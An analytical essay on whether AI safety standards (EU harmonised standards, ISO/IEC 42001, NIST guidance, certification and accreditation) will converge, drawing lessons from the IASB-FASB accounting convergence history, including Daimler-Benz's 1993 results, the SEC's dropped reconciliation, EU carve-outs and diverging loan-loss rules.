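# Will AI Safety Standards Converge? The Evidence from Accounting and from AI

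## AI safety standards, accounting standards and the bodies that write them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI so that it does no harm. An international committee writes some of them, a US government institute writes others, and European standards organisations draft more at the European Union's request. The leading AI companies also publish their own rules. These documents cover many of the same topics, but they differ in vocabulary, in scope and in what they accept as proof. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), lists several causes of these differences. Governments ask for standards that fit their own laws, standards bodies start new projects where a small revision would do, and some participants use the drafting to push policy or trade interests. The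 ICC represents businesses, which would prefer to comply with one set of standards rather than several.

Financial accounting has had the same problem for much longer. Companies in different countries used to report under national rules, so the same year's trading could produce a profit under one country's rules and a loss under another's. Since 1973 standard-setters have tried to replace these with common rules. They have partly succeeded, and their record can be used to judge the prospects for convergence in AI safety standards.

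### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Trade lawyers likewise distinguish standards from "technical regulations", which are mandatory. According to a course text from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the difference matters most at the border, where a country can keep out an imported product that fails a technical regulation, while a product that departs from a standard may still be sold if buyers want it.

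Voluntary standards nevertheless become hard to avoid, most directly when the law cites them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. European standards organisations supply the detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the Commission finds that a finished standard satisfies the Act, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume a system built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authorities must show that the system falls short. *Article 40* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption to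 the requirements that the standard covers. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a harmonised standard, the Commission may restrict or withdraw the reference.

One AI standard has completed the process from drafting to legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems in July 2026, later than the EU had planned. *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, dates its legal effect to 14 October.

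A provider may still ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance some other way, but that can cost more. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rule for biometric systems as it stood before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. A provider could assess itself only if it applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it had to bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved for the task. The EU also obliges its national standards bodies to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a harmonised one, but no authority can impose such a rule worldwide.

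Contracts can have a similar effect without legislation. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires suppliers of AI systems to declare every year that they meet Microsoft's data-protection requirements, and to support the AI part of that declaration with independent evidence. They can pay an assessor to check them against Microsoft's own text or submit a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its declaration receives no new orders within the programme's scope until it complies, so compliance is barely voluntary for a small firm that depends on Microsoft's business.

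Companies often have to follow accounting rules to gain access to a market. A German carmaker can ignore American accounting requirements unless it wants to list its shares in New York. To list there, it must file accounts in a form that the US regulator accepts.

### Standards for organisations and standards for products

A product standard for car brakes would set a maximum stopping distance and a way to measure it, and anyone with a test track could check the result. A management-system standard would cover how the carmaker runs its processes, including whether someone is responsible for brake faults, staff record them, and managers act on the records. A carmaker could do all of this conscientiously and still sell a car with mediocre brakes.

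ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs its AI, on a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting (ISO, 2023). It covers the organisation as a whole rather than the details of particular AI applications. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates to it. She adds that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certification gives customers useful evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but it does not test the model.

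The European programme includes both types of standard. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which concern how a system performs. The first standard, EN 18286, is a management system standard.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Its simplest form is self-declaration, in which a company examines itself and announces the result. European law relies on this heavily. Under the original Article 43 of the AI Act, providers in seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses assessed their own systems without a notified body. Some companies have called the result "self-certification". The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association of bodies that supervise certifiers, objected to the term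 in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), arguing that a certificate has to come from someone independent. A customer can also send its own auditors to a supplier, which gives more protection than the supplier's word, though only to that customer.

In certification, an independent body audits an organisation and, if satisfied, gives written assurance that it meets specific requirements. This works only for standards that contain requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001. ISO notes that organisations cannot be certified against a document of recommendations. The main US document, the AI Risk Management Framework, has no comparable official certificate.

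The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies, most of them private, do the audits and issue certificates under their own names and logos. People sometimes assume that ISO issued a certificate because it also carries the number of the ISO standard. ISO tries to clear up this confusion in *How to become a certification body*.

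Accreditation bodies, which are usually national, check whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, using a separate set of standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems in general. ISO (2025) published a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, because auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the British Standards Institution, after a pilot. BSI (2025) announced the decision on 17 November 2025, together with a parallel accreditation from the Dutch body. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the national accreditors and has taken over the work of the IAF.

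Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO cautions that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. Two AI companies may therefore both advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when only one of them used a certifier that an accreditation body, such as UKAS, has examined. A buyer has to look up whether each certifier is accredited.

### The bodies and their powers

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. It cannot require anyone to use them, but governments and customers can.

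In the United States the central body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes guidance but does not regulate. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on a 2026 summit of standards experts, White says American companies rely on NIST's documents because they have a patchwork of state laws and no general federal one. White adds that some European organisations have a law but argue that they cannot comply with it effectively without the standards they were promised.

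JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes those European standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft, and only representatives of the national standards bodies may vote to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. JTC 21 can use an ISO standard in full when it fits the AI Act. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit well enough and asked for the text that became EN 18286.

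The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish safety frameworks. Each framework sets rules for which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A developer can rewrite its own framework unless a law or contract prevents it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which developers compare methods and publish guidance.

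Accounting has fewer standard-setting bodies than AI safety, and their roles are clearer. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which most countries now require or allow for listed companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), also private, writes the American rules, known as US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). In the 2002 Norwalk Agreement, the two boards promised to make their rules compatible. Neither board can force companies to follow its rules. In the United States, that power belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that decides which accounting rules listed companies may use.

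The European arrangement for AI looks much like the American one for accounting. In both, a public authority decides the legal force of a private committee's text. NIST is not paired with such an authority, and no federal AI regulator oversees the companies it writes for. This difference affects who could commit the United States to a common standard if the drafters ever agreed on one.

### Convergence and its alternatives

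Fragmentation means that several standards exist for one matter and differ in what they require or accept as proof. Suppose two neighbouring countries, Northland and Southland, both require new cars to carry a label stating their fuel use. Northland measures fuel use at a steady speed on a motorway, while Southland measures it in city traffic, so the same car scores 5 litres per 100 kilometres in Northland and 7 in Southland.

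Convergence is the process by which the two standards come to require the same thing. The governments might agree on a single test drive, half motorway and half city. They might also converge only partly, by agreeing on a route but keeping different rules on air temperature. If Southland adopts the common test but drops the part where the engine starts cold, it has made a carve-out.

Under mutual recognition, both countries keep their own tests, and each lets in cars that carry the other's label. In an equivalence decision, only one country reviews the other's test and decides that it achieves what its own requires. Microsoft, as a private company, does something similar when it accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of an assessment against its own AI requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* uses "mutual recognition" in a narrower sense, in which countries may accept the results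 of each other's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation. Southland could trust a Northland laboratory to run the Southland test, and the two countries' standards would remain as different as before.

Reconciliation leaves the rules unchanged and requires the manufacturer to restate its results. The car keeps its Northland label, and the maker adds a sheet for Southland's buyers that restates the 5 litres as 7 and explains the difference. A fixed conversion factor would not work, because a hybrid may use less fuel in town than on the motorway. The maker has to run Southland's test or have data detailed enough to calculate the result. In accounting, a reconciliation shows what profit and other results reported under one set of rules would be under another.

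Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a place, a legal form or a standard in order to face a weaker rule. Once Southland recognises Northland's labels, the maker of a car that does well only at steady speeds will test it in Northland and sell it in Southland's cities, where it burns 7 rather than the 5 shown on its label. Mutual recognition spares honest manufacturers a second test, but it also lets others pick the test that flatters their cars. They gain more from this the more the two tests differ, and the countries avoided settling how much they differ when they chose recognition over convergence.

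### The two questions for AI

Will the separate AI standards converge? If they do not, how would fragmentation weaken assurance? Assurance here means evidence, checked by someone other than its author, that lets outsiders rely on a claim about safety.

Public discussion focuses more on how fragmented standards harm business than on how they harm assurance. At the summit that White covered, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, head of the AI division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warned that a fragmented landscape would bring compliance costs, barriers to deployment across borders and less innovation. These problems affect sellers first. Fragmentation also makes assurance less useful to whoever has to rely on it, such as a hospital choosing between two AI systems with different certificates that cannot tell whether the certificates mean the same thing. A common standard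 might not help the hospital much. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told the same audience that standards describe what good looks like without explaining how to measure it, and two companies that follow identical wording can still produce evidence that nobody can compare.

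## How accounting rules were brought together, 1973 to 2008

In 1973 accountancy bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), the forerunner of the IASB. Its members wrote standards part-time and had no authority over any company, so the standards took effect only where a government, regulator or company chose to use them. Paul Pacter, a former IASB member, writes in *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013) that by 2001 few countries had adopted the standards even for companies selling shares abroad, let alone for domestic ones.

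Companies that did use the standards could still choose between different treatments of some items, according to *Abacus Flying the standard at last*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors. For example, a standard might let a steel merchant assume that it sells either its oldest or its newest steel first. When prices are rising, the oldest steel cost the least, so a merchant that counts it as sold first reports a higher profit. Two merchants with identical trade can then report different profits and both comply. Such options make agreement easier because no country has to abandon its usual method, but they leave investors with accounts that are hard to compare.

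A company that wanted to raise money in several countries had to satisfy each country's regulator. The SEC's *Concept Release* (2000) acknowledged that differences between their requirements could raise companies' costs and hinder the flow of capital across borders. In the United States, a foreign company could either prepare its accounts under US GAAP or keep its home accounts and add a reconciliation covering its profit, main balance-sheet items and cash flows.

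### Daimler-Benz's two results for 1993

In March 1993 the SEC's chairman, Breeden (1993), announced in *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market* that the maker of Mercedes cars would be the first German company to enter the American public markets. More than 200 foreign companies had entered them in the previous three and a half years. Daimler-Benz agreed to publish US GAAP figures alongside its German accounts, and the SEC let it omit some details of earlier years that it did not have. Breeden said German accounting had strong points but was not designed to give public markets the information that investors use to compare companies across countries. He wanted to raise the quality of disclosure and avoid "a global race to the bottom". He could insist because, by his account, the American public market had raised at least as much money in 1992 as all other markets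 combined.

Daimler-Benz's results under American rules shocked analysts. The Independent (1993) reported that a profit of 168 million Deutschmarks (DM) for the first half of 1993 had become a loss of DM 949 million, the company's first since the Second World War. For the full year, the company had a profit of DM 615 million under German rules and a loss of DM 1,839 million under American rules, a difference of about DM 2.5 billion. *Anatomy of a Governance Transformation* (Logue and Seward, 2000) takes the full-year profit and loss figures from a later annual report.

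Daimler-Benz's results for 1992 were almost the same under German rules (DM 1.45 billion) and American rules (DM 1.4 billion), but the choice of rules made a large difference to its results for 1993. Its annual report for 1993, *Positioning for the future*, lists the main differences between the two sets of rules.

| Item | German rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions for future losses | Companies could set aside large sums | Companies could set aside much less |
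| Pensions | Tax law fixed the interest rate in the calculation at 6% | Companies used actual interest rates, allowed for expected pay rises and counted retirees' health care |
| Goodwill (the premium paid for an acquired business) | Companies could charge it to equity at once or spread the cost, generally over 5 to 15 years | Companies spread the cost over up to 40 years |
| Unrealised currency gains and losses | Only losses counted | Both counted |
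| Sale of a business | Counted when the parties signed | Counted when the money changed hands |
| Deferred tax assets (expected future tax savings) | Companies could record them only for adjustments made in combining group accounts | Companies could also record them for past tax losses and valuation differences |

Provisions are the main reason one business could report such different results. A company that sets aside DM 100 million against possible losses lowers its profit that year. If it later decides it does not need the money, it releases the provision, which raises its profit in the year of release. Logue and Seward point out that German rules let managers hide profits in good years and draw on them in bad ones. American rules did not allow excess provisions, so companies could not release them to raise profit in a bad year.

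Daimler-Benz had an operating loss of DM 3.3 billion in 1993. That year it changed its German accounting methods to match US GAAP as closely as it could, which added a one-time DM 2.6 billion to its German profit before tax. The company acknowledged in its annual report that the operating result gave a clearer picture of the year than the reported profit did. Under US GAAP the company was less profitable, but removing the excess provisions added DM 5.8 billion to shareholders' equity.

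Logue and Seward conclude that the American figures tell shareholders more. German accounts had long served lenders as well as shareholders. German companies obtained $4.20 from banks for every dollar they obtained from outside capital markets, compared with 85 cents in the United States, and bankers held seats on Daimler-Benz's supervisory board. A lender with a seat on the board can learn of a bad year before the accounts are published, and may welcome large reserves because they protect the loan. National rules differed partly because companies raised money in different ways, and a joint drafting committee could not change how they did so.

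The listing changed no rules in either country, but the need to reconcile led one large company to move its German accounts as close to American practice as German law allowed.

### The regulators' endorsement and the new board

Reconciling to US GAAP helped a company only in New York. If the world's regulators all accepted the same international standards, a company could prepare one set of accounts for every market. The IASC therefore sought approval from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which the SEC and most other national securities regulators belong. According to an IASC press release, the two bodies agreed in 1995 that the IASC would write an agreed set of "core standards" and IOSCO would then consider endorsing them for companies raising capital abroad. IOSCO commented on each project, and the IASC finished the last one in March 2000.

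IOSCO's 1999 conference in Lisbon had failed to reach an endorsement, and Financial Regulation International's *Breakthrough on global accounting standards* describes the negotiations as delicate and difficult. In May 2000 IOSCO recommended that its members let multinational companies use 30 IASC standards for listings and share offerings outside their home countries. Where a regulator saw unresolved problems, it could still require a reconciliation of certain items, ask for extra disclosures, or specify which of a standard's options a company had to use. The SEC supported the resolution but kept requiring reconciliation for another seven years. Other regulators moved faster. IAS Plus' *IOSCO cites progress toward global accounting standards* (2002) reports an IOSCO survey that found many jurisdictions already letting foreign companies use the standards.

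In May 2000 the IASC's members voted on a restructuring that, according to Accountancy Age, would make its decisions more independent and allow a partnership with national standard-setters. The IASB replaced the IASC in 2001, with mostly full-time members and David Tweedie as its first chair. It could work through a long list of projects alongside the FASB, a workload that a part-time committee would have struggled with. But it depended on voluntary contributions for much of its money, and fewer than 200 companies and organisations helped finance it.

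### Europe adopts the standards

In June 2002 the EU required companies with shares or bonds on its regulated markets to use the IASB's standards in their group accounts from 2005. About 7,000 companies had to switch. Pacter, in the Journal of Accountancy, credits this decision and IOSCO's endorsement with starting a "snowball" of adoptions that had reached roughly 100 countries by 2013. The SEC's *First-Time Application of International Financial Reporting Standards* (2005) made the change easier for European companies with American listings by letting foreign companies that were adopting IFRS file two years of accounts under the new rules instead of the usual three.

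Tweedie later called the EU's choice "in a way inevitable". Arnold's *A Tale of Two Standard Setters*, an account of a discussion between Tweedie and the former FASB chair Robert Herz, explains that Europe had so many national frameworks that IFRS seemed the only option. The EU had given legal force to the work of a private board it did not control, and its officials wanted a say in the standards. The Commission asked the IASB to refer to the EU's accounting directives in its text. Australia and New Zealand, which announced their adoption a few months after the EU, wanted references to their regulations too. The IASB ignored these requests, and Tweedie noticed growing unease about its independence.

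### What the two boards promised

The United States remained outside. The FASB and the IASB met at Norwalk, Connecticut, in September 2002. Their *Memorandum of Understanding: “The Norwalk Agreement”* (2002) committed them to use their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to coordinate future work so that the standards stayed compatible. They planned to remove a group of smaller differences quickly and tackle the larger ones through joint projects. They hoped to publish the first proposed changes in 2003 but set no date for full compatibility.

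According to Pacter, people generally understood "fully compatible" to mean that a company complying with US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. On this reading, the two texts could differ, and IFRS could still permit methods that US GAAP ruled out, so a company complying with IFRS would not necessarily comply with US GAAP. If one board had the clearly better standard, the other would adopt it, and if both standards were poor, the boards would write a new one together. Arnold reports that they worked to converge eight standards in the first four years. In 2006, amid concern about how long this was taking, the SEC advised the boards that it was enough for their standards to share the same principles, without identical wording.

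The FASB and IASB then set themselves targets in *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006). Where both boards' standards were weak, they would replace them rather than spend time reconciling them. The memorandum named 11 major areas, with a goal for each by 2008, and linked the work to ending the SEC's reconciliation requirement by 2009. Most of the goals were modest. The boards promised to issue converged text by 2008 in only two areas, business combinations (mergers and acquisitions) and the measurement of fair value, which is roughly an item's current market price. For revenue, pensions and several other subjects, they promised only to publish a consultation paper or similar document. For leases and intangible assets, such as patents and brands, they promised to decide on the scope and timing of a possible project. The boards said measurable progress would be enough,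 because full consultation on so many subjects would take longer than two years.

By September 2008 the record was mixed. The boards had issued common standards on business combinations. On fair value, the FASB had issued its standard in 2006, but the IASB did not expect to finish its own until 2010. The boards had considered intangible assets and decided against a joint project, which met the 2006 goal but brought the rules no closer. The FASB and IASB's *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) listed seven of the 11 areas in which the boards had finished a common standard, reached similar conclusions or were working together. The seven included intangible assets, and only the business combinations project was complete. The boards set a new target of 2011 for most of the rest.

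The two boards had more success with the smaller differences, where one could copy the other. The IASB issued new standards to bring its rules on borrowing costs and on reporting the results of separate business segments into line with American ones. The FASB adopted the IFRS approach to research and development acquired in a takeover. But by 2008 the FASB was reconsidering which of the remaining small projects were worthwhile, because American companies might soon be able to use IFRS outright.

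### The SEC drops reconciliation

In July 2007 the SEC proposed accepting IFRS accounts from foreign companies without reconciliation, and in November it adopted the change. The rule, the SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), covered financial years ending after 15 November 2007. Its two main conditions were that a company state "explicitly and unreservedly" that its accounts complied with IFRS as issued by the IASB, and that its auditor confirm this without qualification. A company whose accounts departed from the IASB's text in any way still had to provide the reconciliation.

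The SEC also considered the IASB's funding and its progress towards convergence, but made neither a formal condition. Investors had warned that a board funded by voluntary contributions might not look independent. The SEC replied that several countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, had already moved to levies or national payments, and that supporting such efforts would do more good than keeping the reconciliation. Funding was still one of the premises of the decision, and the SEC's chairman raised it again in a warning in 2025. On convergence, the SEC refused to require any particular degree of similarity and gave more weight to whether the process was robust. Some differences would remain anyway. For example, a company may still account for an old merger under the rules that applied when it happened.

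The proposal drew about 125 letters. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and several other objectors argued that dropping reconciliation would hold back further convergence. Maverick Capital, an investment firm, thought there had been too little convergence and gave examples of items it would not have known about from IFRS accounts alone. Objectors also valued reconciliation as a check on auditors, since restating the accounts could reveal mistakes in applying IFRS.

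Other users of accounts, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, told the SEC that the reconciliation was not very useful to them. Nokia and Novartis said analysts rarely asked about theirs. The accounting firm KPMG said that even reconciled accounts were not always directly comparable with an American company's. These opinions came from parties with an interest in the outcome, and researchers later tried to measure the effects. SEC staff had reviewed the accounts of more than 100 foreign companies using IFRS and found problems no more widespread or serious than in US GAAP accounts. Objectors cited the same review as evidence that companies applied IFRS inconsistently.

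The SEC disagreed that convergence would slow if foreign companies no longer had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. It expected investors' demand for comparable accounts to keep the boards working on convergence. It also hoped that easier access to American markets would persuade more foreign companies to use IFRS as the IASB had written it.

### The European carve-out

The insistence on the IASB's own text was a response to how some jurisdictions adapted IFRS. The EU must endorse a new international standard before applying it, and it can leave parts out. IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, required companies to show many financial assets at fair value. The Commission was particularly opposed to it, according to Tweedie, but the IASB published it anyway in December 2003. The EU then adopted it with a carve-out from the rules on hedge accounting.

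Hedge accounting applies when a company buys a financial contract to protect itself against a risk. A bank might buy one in case a change in interest rates reduces the value of its loans. If the bank records changes in the contract's value at once but not the offsetting changes in the loans' value, its profit will swing even though it has reduced its risk. Hedge accounting lets the bank record the two together if it meets certain conditions. The EU relaxed some of these conditions, so a bank could comply with IFRS as adopted by the EU while breaking IFRS as issued by the IASB.

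Few companies used this freedom. The European Commission told the SEC that the carve-out had no practical significance for most European companies with American listings, and Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds said they did not rely on it. Because the carve-out only added an option, a bank that ignored it could comply with both versions, and its auditor could confirm both. European companies worried more that the EU might delay or reject a standard in a way that obliged them to depart from the IASB's text, which would leave them unable to satisfy both the EU and the SEC.

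Many commenters asked the SEC to accept the EU's version too, or at least a reconciliation from it to the IASB's version. The SEC refused because it thought this would do less to promote a single set of standards. For two financial years, it let existing registrants that had used the carve-out reconcile to the IASB's text instead of to US GAAP. After that, they had to follow the IASB's text or go back to reconciling to US GAAP in full. The SEC had no vote on European law, but by requiring this extra reconciliation it could make departures from the international text less attractive to companies that wanted an American listing.

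### Europe recognises American accounts

American companies with securities on European markets faced the reverse risk, that the EU would require them to reconcile their accounts to IFRS or make extra disclosures. By September 2008, according to the FASB and IASB, the European Commission was proposing to remove that risk. In December 2008 it adopted an equivalence decision that let American companies keep filing US GAAP accounts in Europe.

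A European company could now use IFRS in New York, and an American company could use US GAAP in Frankfurt. This resembled mutual recognition, except that each authority could review its own decision alone. Neither decision changed an accounting standard. Where IFRS and US GAAP diverged, they could still produce different results for the same company, as they had for Daimler-Benz in 1993, but investors would no longer be told the size of the difference. Companies also lost a practical reason to press for common rules, because they no longer had to pay for reconciliations.

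### What a single history can prove

The documents from these years are good evidence of how particular decisions came about. In its own report, Daimler-Benz linked the change in its German accounts to its New York listing, and the SEC published its reasons for ending reconciliation along with the objections. The standards on business combinations show that two independent boards can agree on a difficult subject.

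It is much harder to tell from one case which of these steps mattered most. IOSCO's endorsement, the new board, the EU's decision and the Norwalk Agreement all came within about three years, and the use of IFRS spread quickly afterwards. Pacter credits IOSCO and the EU. He knew the institutions well, but nobody can test how many countries would have adopted IFRS without the EU's decision.

The same difficulty affects the dispute over reconciliation. The CFA Institute predicted that dropping it would impede convergence, and relations between the two boards did cool from about 2009. But at the discussion Arnold describes, Tweedie said the boards might have achieved convergence had it not been for the global financial crisis. The SEC's rule took effect in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, so the timing fits both explanations.

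## Why accounting convergence stopped and how the gaps were used

In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the SEC proposed a timetable for moving American companies to IFRS. The SEC would decide in 2011 whether to require the switch, starting in 2014. Some companies could begin using IFRS as early as 2009. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, were also calling for a single set of global standards, according to the IFRS Foundation (2012), which oversees the IASB and raises its money.

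The SEC never decided whether American companies should use IFRS. In February 2010 it restated its support for global standards and told its staff to study whether, when and how American companies might use IFRS. The staff finished in July 2012 without recommending anything. That month the two boards' joint project on financial instruments ran into serious trouble, and Hans Hoogervorst, who had succeeded Tweedie as the IASB's chair, announced that "the era of convergence is coming to an end".

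### What held the SEC staff back

The staff's report found that people in financial reporting around the world generally thought well of the IASB's standards, but it also described obstacles to switching to them, which concerned control, cost, enforcement and funding. In *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments*, SEC accountant Minke-Girard (2012) explained that the study was never meant to determine whether a switch would serve American investors.

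The vast majority of participants in American markets opposed making the IASB's text directly binding in the United States. They were more open to having the FASB review each international standard and write it into US GAAP. SEC staff described a version of this in which the FASB would accept most standards unchanged but could modify one to protect American investors. This would also preserve the term "US GAAP", which appears throughout American laws, regulations and private contracts. A bank loan, for example, may require the borrower to keep its debt below a certain multiple of its US GAAP profit. But the power to modify standards would also allow the FASB to make carve-outs. In 2007 the SEC had refused to accept the EU's version of IFRS because the EU could make carve-outs, and its staff were now considering a similar power for the United States.

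Companies worried more about cost than about principle. Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012) reports that a switch to IFRS would have affected about 10,000 companies that file with the SEC, and that small firms without foreign business were the most concerned. Some companies would also have paid more tax. Suppose the steel merchant described earlier buys one tonne for $100 and a second for $140, then sells one for $160. The profit is $20 if the merchant counts the newer tonne as sold first, and $60 if it counts the older one. US GAAP allows either method, but IFRS prohibits newest-first, and American tax law required companies to use the same inventory method in their accounts and their tax returns. At the 35% federal rate of the time, switching to IFRS would have raised the tax on that sale from $7 to $21. The accounting boards had no power to change the tax law, which was up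 to Congress.

The staff found that the IFRS accounts they reviewed generally complied with the standards, but that companies around the world applied the same standards in different ways. They wanted the IASB's interpretations committee to resolve these differences faster. IFRS also gave little guidance on some subjects, including insurance, mining and oil, and utilities whose prices a regulator sets. The IASB has since worked on these. Boissou and Kumah (2026) describe IFRS 20, its new standard for price-regulated companies, which replaces temporary guidance.

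Funding may have been the largest obstacle. The SEC staff expected seven large accounting firms to provide about a quarter of the IFRS Foundation's 2012 income, although those firms audit the companies that apply the standards. According to Deloitte's *SEC staff report on IFRS* (2012), the staff counted contributors in fewer than 30 countries. The IFRS Foundation counted 69, partly by including countries that paid only royalties and every EU member state behind the European Commission's payment. The Foundation also complained that Americans held 20 to 25% of the seats on its bodies but would contribute only £1.3 million in 2012, when a share based on the size of the US economy would have been just over £4 million.

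The missing £2.7 million was a trivial sum for American capital markets, but it was hard to find anyone with the authority to collect it. American law funds the FASB through fees on companies that issue securities, but the SEC could not raise money for a private foundation in London and might have needed Congress to approve any direct payment.

Supporters of IFRS were disappointed. The American accountants' institute asked the SEC to at least let companies use IFRS, while the CFA Institute warned that failing to act would amount to rejecting IFRS. Paul Beswick of the SEC gave the commission's workload as a reason for the delay. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he told a conference in late 2013 that the commission had many complex matters to handle because of the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation after the crisis, and the JOBS Act, which eased the rules for smaller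 companies raising capital. This supports Tweedie's view that the crisis derailed convergence, but the crisis did not create the objections about control and funding, and the SEC would have had to overcome them without it.

### Loan losses: one demand, two rules

Before the crisis, both boards' rules generally let a bank record a loss on a loan only when there was evidence that something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. Critics said this made banks recognise losses too late. In April 2009 the G20 asked accounting standard-setters to have banks use a broader range of information about credit risk. Both boards agreed that banks should also record losses they expected.

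The FASB and the IASB disagreed about how much of the expected loss to record at the start. After publishing separate proposals they worked on a joint model, but in July 2012 the FASB reconsidered it because its American constituents objected. Hoogervorst called the failure to agree after three years "deeply embarrassing". The IASB issued its rule in 2014 as part of IFRS 9, its standard on financial instruments, and the FASB issued a different one in 2016.

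Under IFRS 9, a bank first records the losses it expects from defaults that may happen in the next twelve months. If a loan's credit risk rises significantly, the bank instead records the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. The American rule requires the bank to record expected lifetime losses from the first day. Under both rules, the bank deducts the expected losses from the value of its loans as an allowance, and any increase in the allowance reduces its profit.

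In this example, a bank has just lent 1,000,000 and expects to lose 1% of it through defaults in the next twelve months and 4% over the life of the loans. The table shows the allowance at the start and after two alternative changes in risk. For simplicity, it leaves out discounting, repayments and actual defaults.

| Situation | IFRS 9 allowance | US allowance | New IFRS 9 charge | New US charge |
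|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Risk rises slightly, to 1.5% over twelve months and 5% over the loans' life | 15,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk rises significantly, to 6% over the loans' life | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Suppose the loans earn the bank 30,000 a year before credit losses. In the first year, the bank reports a profit of 20,000 under IFRS 9 and a loss of 10,000 under US GAAP. If risk rises significantly in the second year, it reports a loss of 20,000 under IFRS 9 and a profit of 10,000 under US GAAP. The two-year total is zero under both rules, but an investor comparing a European bank with an American one that holds the same loans would rank the European bank higher in the first year and the American bank higher in the second.

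Each board had a reasonable case. Lenders set interest rates partly to cover the defaults they expect, so the IASB objected to charging all those losses before the bank had earned any of the interest. The American rule also makes a bank look worse simply because it is lending more. But the FASB's approach builds up a larger allowance before trouble arrives, and banks don't have to decide when an increase in risk has become significant. Under IFRS 9, the bank in the middle row of the table would need an allowance of 50,000 instead of 15,000 if it judged the increase to be significant. IFRS 9 presumes a significant increase once payments are more than 30 days late, but a bank can rebut that presumption, and much of the assessment depends on the bank's own models. As a result, even two banks that both follow IFRS 9 can be hard to compare.

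This gap has mainly made it harder for investors to compare banks. A bank's home country usually determines which rule it follows, and few banks would move their headquarters to change when they record an allowance. Without a reconciliation, investors in a European bank listed in New York have to estimate the effect themselves.

### Revenue and leases

The boards agreed much more closely on revenue. In May 2014 they issued standards with almost identical text, replacing thin guidance in IFRS and a large collection of industry rules in US GAAP. Under these standards, a company identifies what it has promised a customer, divides the price among those promises, and records revenue as it fulfils each one. A phone company that sells a handset and two years of service for a single price must split that price between them. Both boards had wanted to replace their old rules, which probably made agreement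 easier than on loan losses, where American and international constituents favoured different models.

Even here, the two standards define "probable" differently. Both apply the model to a contract only if it is "probable" that the customer will pay. In IFRS this means more likely than not, while in US GAAP it means likely, which accountants often take to be about 75 or 80%. A contract with a customer who has a 65% chance of paying therefore passes the test under IFRS and may fail it under US GAAP. The boards expected few such cases, because companies seldom agree to supply customers who may well not pay. Still, a clause-by-clause comparison of the two standards would miss the difference unless the reader also checked the definitions, and comparisons of AI standards can miss differences in the same way.

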